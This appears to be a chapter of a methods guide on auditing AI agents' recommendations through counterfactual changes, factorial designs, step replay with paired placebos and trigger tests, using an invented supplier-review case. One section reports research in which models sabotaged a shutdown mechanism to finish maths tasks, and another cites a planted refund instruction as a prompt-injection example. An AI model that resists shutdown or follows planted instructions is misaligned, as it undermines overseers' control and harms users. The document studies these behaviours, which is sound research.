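A change test can also miss a system that is sensitive to the order of its records, because moving records can alter what the system remembers without altering any decision in the test. Xu and colleagues' test missed one such system because too few of its decisions changed to reach their threshold.

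### Adding or removing one document

Many agents now work with skills, which are short written instructions for a particular kind of job. A company can test whether a skill matters by running the agent with and without it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues did this for 49 programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). The average share of tests passed rose by only 0.3 percentage points, and on 45 tasks it didn't change.

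Their software then compared the two transcripts for each task. It divided each run into phases, matched similar stretches of reasoning and recorded where the actions differed. It found 696 differences and attached 522 labels to them for patterns of influence. Some patterns were helpful, such as adding a check for an unusual case that the skill mentions, while others were harmful, such as copying a version number from the skill into a project where it didn't fit.

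The pass rate hardly moved partly because the agent already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 of the tasks without the skill. Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel each other out. On one task, the skill raised the share of tests passed from 64% to 79%, but the agent used 22 times as many tokens. On another, the share fell from 100% to 80%. The skill ended with a step called "commit and document", and the agent stopped there instead of going on to check its work. None of the software's five labels covered this failure.

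The main weakness is that each task was run only once with the skill and once without. Two runs without the skill would also differ, and nobody measured by how much, so the 696 differences include an unknown amount of chance variation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive, not causal. Some of the labels are better evidence than the raw count because they require the agent's output to match text in the skill, but no person checked them against a set of correct answers. The budget could have covered three runs per condition on 17 tasks, which would have been a better choice for supporting a claim about what a skill causes.

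A whole document contains many premises, so if removing the company's purchasing manual changed the recommendation about S, the auditor would still have to remove one rule at a time to find the one responsible. It would also help to replace the manual with a placebo, such as an irrelevant manual of the same length, because a shorter input might itself affect the agent's recommendation.

### Ambiguous instructions and resistance to shutdown

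Changing one instruction can also help test an explanation of an agent's behaviour. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was a drive for self-preservation. Another was that the models had been given two incompatible instructions without being told which took priority.

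Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request maths problems one by one and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a message that the next request would shut the machine down. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately made that request.

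| Instructions | When shutdown comes | Complied |
|---|---|---|
| Original | During the task | 7% |
| Warn that a shutdown message may come and require compliance | During the task | 84% |
| State that shutdown takes priority over everything else | During the task | 100% |
| Same priority, plus a threat to wipe and replace the model | During the task | 100% |
| Original | After the task | 100% |

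Not all of the 93% of runs that failed the strict test in the first row involved sabotage. Many tried to submit answers early or save results. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, tested 500 times in each of the last three versions, never resisted shutdown.

These results are strong evidence that the resistance depended on the conflict between instructions, but weaker evidence of which wording resolved it. The version with 100% compliance also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore combines two changes. Palisade tried its own clarifications and still found some resistance, and its wording also worked less well when Google DeepMind tested it in DeepMind's own set-up.

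A reader commented on the post that "ambiguity" is the wrong explanation. The reader argued that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown would help it finish the task, but gives this reasoning less weight than an explicit order. The experiment shows what the behaviour depended on, but both explanations predict the results in the table, so deciding between them needs other evidence. In many of the runs where the model failed to comply, it considered in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so it might behave differently if a shutdown seemed real.

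Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for self-preservation remains possible. They report results for the threat of replacement only with the clear priority rule, which may have been enough to override such a preference. A mild preference might affect the model's behavior only when the model faces both a threat and an unclear instruction. Testing this would require combining the threat with the original, unclear wording.

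### Two changes that matter only together

Two assumptions interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. Suppose the auditor in the invented case tests a higher tariff on the rival's parts and a higher break fee for leaving S.

| Share of runs that recommend "drop" | Current tariff | Higher tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Current break fee | 90% | 89% |
| Higher break fee | 88% | 15% |

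The tariff alone lowers the share by one point and the fee alone by two. If the effects added up, both together would leave it at 87%, but the actual figure is 15%, so the interaction is 72 points. An auditor who tested only single changes would report that neither premise matters much, and the company might drop S just before both costs rose.

Interactions like this are common in decisions with a threshold. Suppose switching to the rival would save $100,000, and the tariff and the higher fee would each cost $60,000. With either change alone, the company would still save $40,000 by dropping S, but with both it would lose $20,000. The costs add up, but the recommendation changes only when the saving disappears. The auditor could have seen the danger in the single-change runs by also recording the agent's estimate of the saving, which would have fallen from $100,000 to $40,000 each time.

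Testing the combination need not cost much. Ten runs in each of the four cells would cost the company $2,000 and have a better than 90% chance of detecting an interaction this large. Testing only the baseline, tariff and fee conditions, with 62 runs each, would cost $9,300 and miss the reversal. Small interactions cost more to detect than single effects of the same size, because the estimate combines chance variation from four cells instead of two.

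ReplayLens found an interaction between action names and scores in a real model, GPT-6 Astra. When the history included scores, renaming the actions in both the history and the menu had no effect on the model's choices. When Xu and colleagues hid the scores, the same renaming produced a response of 0.125 for readable names and almost none for meaningless labels. Names apparently influenced the model only when it couldn't see scores.

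### How much single changes leave unexplored

*How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against changing one factor at a time in sensitivity analysis, the study of which inputs account for the uncertainty in a mathematical model's output. Suppose two factors can each vary from −1 to 1. Their combinations form a square, and the analysis starts at its centre. Changing one factor means moving straight up, down, left or right by at most 1, so every point tested lies within the circle that just fits in the square. The circle covers π ÷ 4, or 79%, of the square and leaves out the corners.

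With three factors, the square becomes a cube and the circle a ball that fills 52% of it. For an even number of factors *k*, the ball's share is

π^(*k*/2) ÷ [(*k*/2)! × 2^*k*]

With ten factors, the largest ball that fits inside the cube of possible inputs fills π⁵ ÷ (120 × 1,024), or 0.25%, of it. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, point out that even this overstates what single changes cover, because they reach only a few lines through the ball. Many premises in an agent's decision have only two relevant values. Ten of those give 1,024 combinations, and a baseline plus ten single changes covers 11 of them, or about 1%.

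The argument measures how many combinations the analyst has left unexplored, but not how much goes wrong in them. If the effects of the factors add up, single changes are enough to predict every combination. Some of the unexplored combinations may also be very unlikely in practice. But an auditor seldom knows in advance that effects add up, and has little reason to expect it when the recommendation can take only two values.

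Changing one factor at a time is still popular. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that about a third relied on this method, although few of the models were clearly linear. The method is attractive partly because any change in the output must come from the one factor that changed, and partly because changing many factors together is more likely to make a model crash. With an agent, the corresponding danger is a set of documents that contradict one another.

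### Designs that change several premises at once

A full factorial design tests every combination of two values for each factor, which takes 2^*k* settings for *k* factors. A factor's effect is the average result at its new value minus the average at its old value. For S, the average share of "drop" is 89% with the current tariff and 52% with the higher one, so the higher tariff lowers the share by 37 points. Changing the break fee shifts it by 38 points. Neither premise seemed to matter in the single-change tests, but both show large effects here because half the settings in each average include the other change.

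With ten premises, a full design needs 1,024 settings. A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset, but it cannot separate some effects, a problem called aliasing. Suppose the auditor adds a third change, to S's warehouse address, which has no effect. To save money, the auditor tests only four settings: each change alone, and all three together. The shares of "drop" are 89% for the tariff, 88% for the fee, 90% for the address and 15% for all three. The address appears to have an effect of (90 + 15) ÷ 2 − (89 + 88) ÷ 2 = −36 points. The difference actually comes from the interaction between the tariff and the fee, which this design cannot distinguish from the effect of the address.

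A second subset of runs can resolve the confusion. *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal* (Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea, 2008) describes a computer model of a nuclear reactor accident that had seven factors and took half a day to compute each run. The first eight runs suggested that four factors affected the peak fuel temperature. Surprisingly, one of them was factor E, with an apparent effect of −30.5 degrees. Eight further runs, chosen to separate single factors from pairs, reduced E's effect to about 2 degrees. An interaction between factors A and C had probably caused the original result. The analysts used 16 runs instead of the 128 in a full design, but they did not strictly prove that A and C were responsible, because other pairs would have produced the same pattern. They relied on the rule of thumb that factors with no effect of their own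 rarely have important interactions.

Morris screening also changes one factor at a time, but repeats the changes from different starting points. The analyst picks a random combination, changes each factor in turn without resetting the others, then repeats the process from another random combination. With *r* starting points and *k* factors, this takes (*k* + 1) × *r* settings. A factor is important if changing it has a large average effect. If the effect varies widely between starting points, the factor either interacts with others or has a nonlinear effect, and the method can't distinguish between the two. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so later versions average their absolute values. With an agent, chance also adds to the variation. Two unchanged runs of the purchasing agent would disagree 18% of the time, so each setting needs several runs.

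Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the factors. A factor's first-order index is the share of variance that fixing its value would remove, on average. Its total index also includes the factor's interactions with others. If each of the four cells for S is equally likely, the tariff alone accounts for 33% of the variance between cells, the break fee alone for 35% and their interaction for 32%, so the tariff's total index is 65%. These shares would change if a higher tariff were unlikely, so the analyst has to state how probable each value is. The usual way to estimate the indices for *k* factors takes *N* × (*k* + 2) runs, where *N* is often in the hundreds or thousands.

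The table compares plausible designs for ten premises at $50 a run.

| Method | Settings × runs at each | Cost | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 11 × 62 | $34,100 | The effect of each premise from the actual starting point | All interactions |
| Fractional factorial | 32 × 4 | $6,400 | The average effect of each premise | Which of several aliased pairs interacts |
| Full factorial | 1,024 × 1 | $51,200 | Interactions between the chosen values | Effects at other values |
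| Morris, 10 starting points | 110 × 10 | $55,000 | Important premises, and those with varying effects | Which premises interact with each other |
| Sobol, *N* = 500 | 6,000 × 1 | $300,000 | Each premise's share of the variance, alone and in total | Whether a premise favours "drop" or "keep" |

The fractional design needs fewer runs than single changes because every run helps to estimate all ten effects. Each comparison uses 64 runs against 64, about as many as the 62 against 62 for a single change. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea note that this gain in precision matters only where results vary by chance. It therefore matters for agents, which, unlike the computer models they study, do not always give the same output for the same input. The averages can still hide an effect that appears only when four or five premises change together, so trigger tests should look for such rare combinations.

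For the single recommendation about S, the company could begin by adding one condition in which every listed premise changes in S's favour. The 62 runs would cost $3,100. If the agent still recommends dropping S, smaller or fewer changes are unlikely to reverse the recommendation, provided each change affects it in the expected direction. If the agent switches to "keep", the auditor can restore the premises one at a time. In the example with the tariff and the fee, restoring either one would bring "drop" back to nearly 90%, so the company would know to watch both.

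## Replacing single steps of a recorded run

An assumption test changes the information an agent starts with. It cannot explain why 2 of the 20 baseline reruns in the invented case kept supplier S, because all 20 started with the same documents and instructions. The agent must have acted differently during those two runs. If it found a document that it missed in the other 18, the company should know before it drops S.

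Step replacement can locate where a recorded run's outcome diverged from those of fresh runs. The harness restores the agent's state from just before a chosen step, and the agent continues from there. The outcome was already close to certain at that step if most continuations end the way the recorded run did, and still open if they end the way fresh runs do.

Replaying a step once with a different action is not enough to measure its effect. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which presents a method for training programming agents, describes a run in which the agent read a test file at its third turn and then fixed a numerical bug. In a second continuation from that turn, the agent read the documentation instead and failed. The method gives the choice of file full credit for the success, but the paper warns that a single pair of random continuations does not establish what one action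 contributed.

### Narrowing down a 5,000-step run

In the invented case, the auditor takes one of the two runs that kept S and replays it 20 times without changes from each of nine points spaced 500 steps apart.

| Replays start at step | Replays that keep S |
|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline reruns) | 2 of 20 |
| 500 | 2 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 20 |
| 1,500 | 1 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 3 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 17 of 20 |
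| 3,000 | 18 of 20 |
| 3,500, 4,000 and 4,500 | 20 of 20 each |

Replays that start later cost less. If every step costs about the same, these 180 replays cost $4,500. The share of replays that kept S hardly changed before step 2,000 but had jumped by step 2,500. Replaying from nine more points within that stretch, 50 steps apart, costs another $4,950 and narrows the location of the jump to steps 2,200 to 2,250, which a person can read in two hours. At step 2,212, the agent opened a letter in which the inspector withdrew the bad report from March.

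The agent did other things in those 50 steps, so the auditor still has to test the letter itself. In 62 replays from just before step 2,212, the harness returns an unrelated letter of similar length and withholds the real one for the rest of the run. The agent keeps S in only 9 of these replays, compared with 54 of 62 when it receives the real letter. A text search of the other transcripts shows that the agent never opened the letter in the 18 runs where it dropped S. Those runs had the same result because the agent relied in each one on a report that the inspector had withdrawn.

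The search costs about $12,900, slightly more than reading the full transcript once, but a reading could not have shown that the letter made the difference. The search works because the share jumps. If it had risen gradually from 10% to 100%, many steps would have contributed, and the auditor could not have singled one out. The auditor would also miss a rise and fall between two checkpoints.

### Five ways to change a step

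Shah's Causal Agent Replay defines five changes that an auditor can make at a given step before the agent continues.

| Operation | What changes | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model makes the choice again | The agent chooses again which document to open |
| Force an action | The auditor dictates the agent's choice | The agent opens the inspector's letter |
| Replace an observation | The tool returns something else | An unrelated letter arrives |
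| Edit the context | The history before the step is different | An early note about S's reputation is missing |
| Swap the policy | Another model takes over from this step | A newer model finishes the review |

Resampling is the mildest of these because it changes only the outcome of random sampling. Shah uses it to investigate which step caused a failure. In one example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The tool call only carries out the decision made one step earlier, even though it looks like the mistake.

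Redrawing an early step means the agent has to make all its later choices again, so a large effect does not identify the step responsible. In the run that kept S, for example, redrawing step 1 would change the outcome to "drop" about 90% of the time, even if the agent only opened a folder at that step.

Shah looks for the point of commitment, the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect that chance cannot explain. Redrawing a later step no longer rescues the run. On an artificial three-step process with a known decisive step in the middle, this rule found the right step. On a real run, the step it picks may depend on the number of replays. With 20 replays from each point, it would probably pick a step near the inspector's letter. With 500, it could pick one around step 3,000, where one replay in ten still changes course.

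### An inert step with the same score as the decisive one

Mahale built a four-step process to show how far a redrawn step can mislead:

- Step 0 flips a coin that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, returns 0 or 1 with equal probability.
- Step 2 flips another coin that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the result of step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reverses it.

The outcome is the average of the results of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run, both results were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows the change in the average outcome when the auditor redraws each step.

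| Step | Fresh randomness afterwards | Original randomness afterwards | Later steps held to their recorded results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (decisive retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2 (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first column, redrawing step 0 also repeats the coin flip at step 1. The average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5, as it does when the auditor redraws step 1 directly. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal for every possible recorded run of this process, so more replays would not reveal a difference between them.

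In the second column, every later step reuses the random number it had in the recorded run. Step 3 copies step 1 if its random number is below 0.9, and the recorded number was 0.77. Redrawing step 0 now changes nothing, because step 1 reuses its number and again returns 1. Redrawing step 1 gives 0 half the time, and step 3 copies that 0, so the average outcome is still 0.5.

The third column separates a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps. With step 3 held at 1, redrawing step 1 lowers the outcome by only 0.25, so the other 0.25 came through step 3. However, this estimate relies on an unlikely combination, because step 3 would return 1 only one time in ten when step 1 returns 0.

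### Why a zero does not prove a step inert

Keeping the original randomness gives every inert step a score of exactly zero, but the decisive step can score zero too. In about one recorded run in ten, step 3 reverses the result of step 1. One of the two results is then 1 and the other 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever step 1 returns. Redrawing step 1 with the original randomness therefore doesn't change the outcome, although step 1 has a direct effect of size 0.25 in that run. The direct effect and the effect through step 3 cancel exactly, so further replays cannot reveal them. The cancellation disappeared when Mahale gave the two results unequal weights.

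A step can also score zero because the redraw never changes it. If step 3 always copied step 1, redrawing step 3 would return the recorded result every time and show no effect, however important the step was. The auditor should report how often the redrawn step differed from the original. If it never did, the auditor can measure the step's effect only by forcing a different action.

Opposing effects also make percentages misleading. A retrieval might directly support approving a loan while causing a later check to raise a flag. In a numerical example from Mahale, the direct effect is −0.10 and the effect through later steps is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The share that passed through later steps would then be 133%. The separate effects, with their signs, are easier to interpret.

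Mahale then applied two rules to 60 random runs of the process. Shah's rule selected step 3, the tool call, in all 60. The other rule, which chooses the step with the largest effect under the original randomness, selected step 1, the retrieval, in 52. Mahale does not treat either as wrong, because they identify different kinds of step. The outcome became inevitable at step 3, but step 1 was the step whose own result made the difference. An audit report has to state which kind of step it identifies, because a company that wants to stop a bad decision needs to know the last moment at which it can intervene, while one that wants to improve the agent should probably start with the retrieval.

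Companies can rarely hold an agent's randomness fixed. After one step changes, the model reads different text, its token probabilities shift, and the same random number may select a different token. Even with the best matching method, the original and changed runs differ at a token with a probability equal to the distance between their two sets of token probabilities. If that distance were 0.001 at every token, the runs would stay identical for 1,000 tokens only 37% of the time, and the invented agent writes 4 million tokens. Mahale tested the matching on artificial distributions, not on a language model.

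### The paired placebo

A different baseline avoids much of this difficulty. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare replays that start with a replacement action with replays that start from the same state but keep the agent's original action. Everything afterwards is fresh in both sets. They call the second set a paired placebo and define the score, causal repair, as

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

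The same comparison distinguishes between the steps in Mahale's process without fixed randomness. Redrawing step 0 gives an average outcome of 0.50, and so does keeping step 0 and redrawing everything after it, so the difference is zero. Redrawing step 1 also gives 0.50, but keeping it gives 0.95, a difference of −0.45. A step whose direct and indirect effects cancel on average would still score zero.

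The placebo matters because many failed runs succeed on a second try. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures of multi-agent systems. The best of three methods that restart the whole task repaired 6.90% of the failures within three attempts, while a single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.15%. Canale and Soulis point out that earlier replay studies, including this one, report no paired placebo, so it is hard to know how many of those repairs happened by chance.

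### How well models find the step to fix

Canale and Soulis used the placebo to test whether AI models can diagnose another agent's failure. The failures came from small models in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, handled product recalls and sent emails. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task, including the original, and at most 20% of unchanged replays from its first irreversible action succeeded. This left 62 repeatable failures, averaging 66 steps.

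Each of 13 models was given the complete run, was told that it had failed, and had to name one step and one replacement action. The models could not pass advice to the agent, because the software removed or shortened any free text. The agent then continued the run five times after the replacement action and five times after its original action.

Grok 4.7 from xAI scored highest, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63). The lowest score was +32.3, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the results do not establish a ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points at that setting. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. As a check, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at random steps. These replays succeeded 27.7% of the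 time but scored about zero (−0.6) against the placebo. Without the placebo, a method that changed nothing would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

One failure shows how much the exact correction matters. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and after 44 steps the automatic check found that its email was missing something. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the placebo. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. None of the five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five when the original refund was kept, so the change scored −60 points. Keeping the original refund worked better because the agent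 then wrote a new email.

A successful repair does not prove that the chosen step was the original cause. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount could repair the run.

In a second test, a supervising model saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one action per run. It did not know whether the run would fail. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the failures afterwards but only +30.6 on the same 62 runs when it had to prevent them, a difference of 14.5 points (95% interval 5 to 23). It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant gap, so the weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1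 Sol. Even so, explaining past failures well is not enough reason to choose a model as a live supervisor.

All of these results come from one simulated workplace, and a single agent model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Why agreement with labels is a weak test

Most earlier tests of fault-finding compare a model's answer with the step someone labelled as the decisive mistake. People can apply such labels fairly consistently. In Luan and colleagues' data, three annotators independently chose the same step in 73.88% of failures. But their agreement does not show that changing the step would have changed the outcome.

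A trivial rule can also score well against these labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, agrees with 67% to 96% of the labels in the sets they examined. They then used replay on 596 failures of a customer service agent to find the first action that made the correct final database state unreachable. Only 66 failures (11.1%) contained such an action. In the others, the agent had stopped before finishing, and by convention the label marked the point where it stopped, usually near the end. On failures where replay could confirm a decisive step, the last-step rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule of this kind.

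This shortcut does not raise replay scores. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. They also ranked the 13 models by how often each chose the step that most of the others chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure, with 87% agreement, but eighth on repair.

### Steps that fail only jointly

A failure may require two mistakes together. Correcting either one then prevents the failure, so testing single steps attributes almost all of the failure to each. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoids this double counting. It is calculated by adding the steps one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much each step changes the result.

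Shah tested this on an artificial process that fails only if steps 0 and 1 both go wrong, and a third step has no influence. The total effect of 0.91 in Shah's formula corresponds to a 30% chance that a redrawn step goes wrong.

| Steps kept as recorded (both wrong) | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Only step 0 | 0.30 |
| Only step 1 | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

Keeping step 0 raises the chance of failure by 0.21 (from 0.09 to 0.30) if it comes first and by 0.70 (from 0.30 to 1) if it comes second. The average is 0.455, and step 1 gets the same, so the two add up to the total of 0.91. Shah's software, which estimates these values from random samples, returned 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Redrawing one step and everything after it would give step 0 an effect of 0.91 and step 1 an effect of 0.70, which add up to 1.61, far more than the total.

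The number of combinations doubles with every step, so nobody could test them all in a run of 5,000 steps. An auditor could divide the invented run into ten phases and sample 100 random orders of those phases, which would take 1,000 runs and cost up to $50,000. Some combinations would make little sense. For example, if the auditor redraws an early phase but keeps a later one as recorded, the agent may quote a letter it never opened.

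### Deleting documents and editing reasoning

Step replacement can also show which documents matter to a search, including those that do not contain the answer. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. Its first search returned a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. A person could not answer the question from this passage alone, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

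Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a small model as an agent on 1,000 questions that require several facts. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. They then combined the changes in the quality of the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns into one score. Across 23,322 deletions, this score was almost unrelated to whether the document alone helped a separate model answer the question (a rank correlation of −0.026). By their measure, 35.7% of the documents, which they call bridge documents, helped the agent but not the separate model.

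That share is weaker evidence than it looks. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that only 3.3% of documents helped the separate reader at all, so the share would be 35.6% even if the two measures were unrelated. They also report no replays with nothing deleted. Deleting any text can change a model's choice between nearly tied options, and the agent's answers were very slightly better on average after a deletion. Some of the apparent bridge documents may therefore be due to chance, and a paired placebo would show how many.

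Their second experiment supports the idea that documents matter by steering the agent's search. Names and topics that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. In the supplier case, the March report might similarly matter by prompting the agent to search for more complaints.

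An auditor can edit the agent's written reasoning too. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a statement that contradicted it, and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same on 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but on only 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning about facts is "Reasoning Theater", meaning that it does not drive the answer.

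The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The agent often corrected the contradiction in a later step, so later reasoning may have produced the unchanged answer. In one case, the edited step was a false claim that humans do not cause climate change, which a working agent should reject. The paper is also unclear about its sample, describing 500 questions in one place and an audit of 30 reasoning traces in another.

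A purchasing agent cannot have learned S's defect rate in training, so editing a note about that rate would be a better test. If the auditor changes the rate in the note from 6% to 2% and the recommendation stays the same, the auditor should then check whether the agent went back to the inspection reports. If so, the agent corrected the note; otherwise, the recommendation probably did not depend on it.

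### Cost, side effects and lost states

Redrawing each of the invented run's 5,000 steps 20 times would cost about $2.5 million, so the auditor started with nine points. The ReplayRCA study used much shorter runs and still took 66,074 model calls and 822 million input tokens. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that replaying a random subset of decisions can recover the average difference between two choices, if the analysis corrects for the sampling. A company could use this method to learn whether an extra search is usually worthwhile, but not to find the decisive step in one run.

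In some replays, the agent will try to take actions that the harness must not repeat, such as sending S another email. Mahale wants the harness to block these actions and record each block. Otherwise the results may come only from runs in which the agent never tried to contact S. If 8 of 20 replays stop because an action was blocked, and 11 of the other 12 recommend dropping S, the apparent rate is 92%. The true rate for all 20 could be from 55% to 95%, depending on how the 8 would have ended.

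Restoring a state is easiest in a simulation, where Canale and Soulis could repeat every recorded action and check that each result matched exactly. Luan and colleagues worked with three widely used agent frameworks on web tasks. Their software restarts the system, supplies the recorded model outputs and tool results, and stops if any request differs from the record. The agent runs freely only from the chosen step. Replays reproduced the original failure 80.78% of the time, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns, even though both used temperature 0.

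Luan and colleagues guarantee the restored state only if the framework behaves predictably once it receives the recorded results, and if the auditor can reset, isolate or restore everything outside the framework. The auditor cannot restore anything the harness discarded without recording, such as an agent's working memory that was summarised and then deleted.

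## Checking triggers

Replays show which steps mattered under the conditions of one recorded run. Those conditions may change before the company acts on the recommendation, and some changes should reverse it. In the invented case, under its brief, the agent must keep supplier S if S's defect rate falls below 1.5%. The rate was well above that when the agent recommended dropping S, so the recorded run can't show whether the agent would follow the rule.

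### Testing a written limit

The rule is a declared trigger, so the auditor knows the right answer on one side of the limit. The auditor tests rates just above the limit, at it and just below it. The test at the limit matters because an agent could easily read "below 1.5%", which excludes 1.5%, as "1.5% or less". As in an assumption test, the auditor has to change the rate everywhere it appears, including the inspection counts used to calculate it. Fifty runs at each rate cost $2,500.

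| S's defect rate | What the brief requires | Runs that recommend "drop" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | Either answer is allowed | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 1.5% | Either answer is allowed | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| 1.4% | Keep S | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| 0.7% | Keep S | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The auditor doesn't need a baseline to call the result at 1.4% a failure, because each of those 44 runs broke the rule. The agent does respond to the defect rate, since it usually keeps S when the rate is 0.7%, but it switches too late. An auditor who tested only 4% and 0.7% would have seen mostly correct answers and missed the problem.

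To find where the agent switches, the auditor repeatedly halves the range between 0.7% and 1.4%, with 20 runs at each midpoint. At 1.05%, 15 of 20 runs recommend "drop", so the switching point is lower. At 0.88%, only 5 of 20 do, so it is higher. At 0.97%, 8 of 20 do, but the 95% interval runs from 22% to 61%, so the true share could be above or below half. The auditor stops there, having spent $3,000, and reports a switching point of about 1.0%.

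One run at each midpoint would not be enough. If the true share of "drop" at 1.05% is 75%, a single run has a one in four chance of sending the search into the wrong half, and later runs can't correct this. With 20 runs, the chance that the majority would be wrong is less than one in 200.

Halving also assumes that the share of "drop" recommendations moves in one direction as the defect rate falls. At 0.1%, the agent might suspect S of falsifying its reports and again recommend dropping it. A search between 0.7% and 1.4% would miss this, so the auditor should try a few widely spaced values first.

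The switching point can suggest a cause. Suppose another 0.5% of S's parts are damaged in transit. If the agent counts these as defects, the total reaches 1.5% when the defect rate is 1.0%, the rate at which the agent switches. The auditor can test this explanation at a defect rate of 1.15%. The agent should mostly drop S when transit damage is 0.5% and mostly keep S when it is 0.2%. If it does, the company may decide that the brief is at fault for not defining a defect.

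### Late news and the order of events

An agent that applies a rule correctly at the start of a run may not apply it near the end, after it has drafted its recommendation. To test this, the auditor restores the recorded run at different steps and adds a new quarterly report with a defect rate of 0.5%, low enough that the agent normally keeps S.

| Step at which the report arrives | Replays that recommend "drop" |
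|---|---|
| 500 | 2 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 |
| 4,500 | 13 of 20 |

These 60 replays cost about $1,500, because the later ones have fewer steps left to run. They show that the agent often fails to reconsider when the news comes late. The company could close the file before the agent starts, or start a new run whenever an important document arrives.

The auditor should also vary the order in which the agent reads about separate events. If S's defect rate has fallen and S has missed a delivery, the correct answer under the brief is the same whichever document the agent opens first. But the order of the events themselves can change the answer, because a rate that fell to 0.5% in May and rose to 3% in June no longer meets the condition. The auditor therefore keeps the dates fixed while changing the reading order, then changes the dates in a separate test.

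### Combinations of known conditions

An undeclared trigger may be a combination of ordinary circumstances. For example, the agent might reverse its recommendation only when S's contract is about to expire, the rival offers a discount and a letter from S mentions a lawyer. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards agency, describes ten conditions that can each be on or off. Together they have 1,024 possible settings, but there are only 120 ways to choose three of the ten.

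Three on-off conditions have eight possible settings, so the 120 groups have 960 settings in total. Each test covers 120 of them, one for every group. A covering array is a set of tests that includes every setting of every group at least once. A smaller example has three conditions and covers every setting of every pair.

| Test | Contract about to expire | Rival offers a discount | Letter mentions a lawyer |
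|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests cover every pair of conditions, while testing every combination of all three conditions would take eight. For ten conditions, LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives an array of 13 tests that covers every combination of yes and no for any three of them.

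A covering array only makes sure that a failing combination appears somewhere. It is not meant for estimating average effects, as a fractional factorial design is. NIST contrasts covering arrays with orthogonal arrays, in which each combination occurs equally often. A covering array exists for every set of conditions and is never larger than an orthogonal array, which does not always exist.

With five runs of each test, the 13 tests would cost the company $3,250. The auditor could flag any test in which at most two of the five runs recommend "drop". If a combination of conditions cuts the share of "drop" recommendations from 90% to 10%, the auditor will flag it 99% of the time. There is about a 10% chance that at least one test is flagged by luck, so the auditor reruns every flagged test. The auditor also reverses one condition at a time in the flagged test to find out which conditions are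 responsible.

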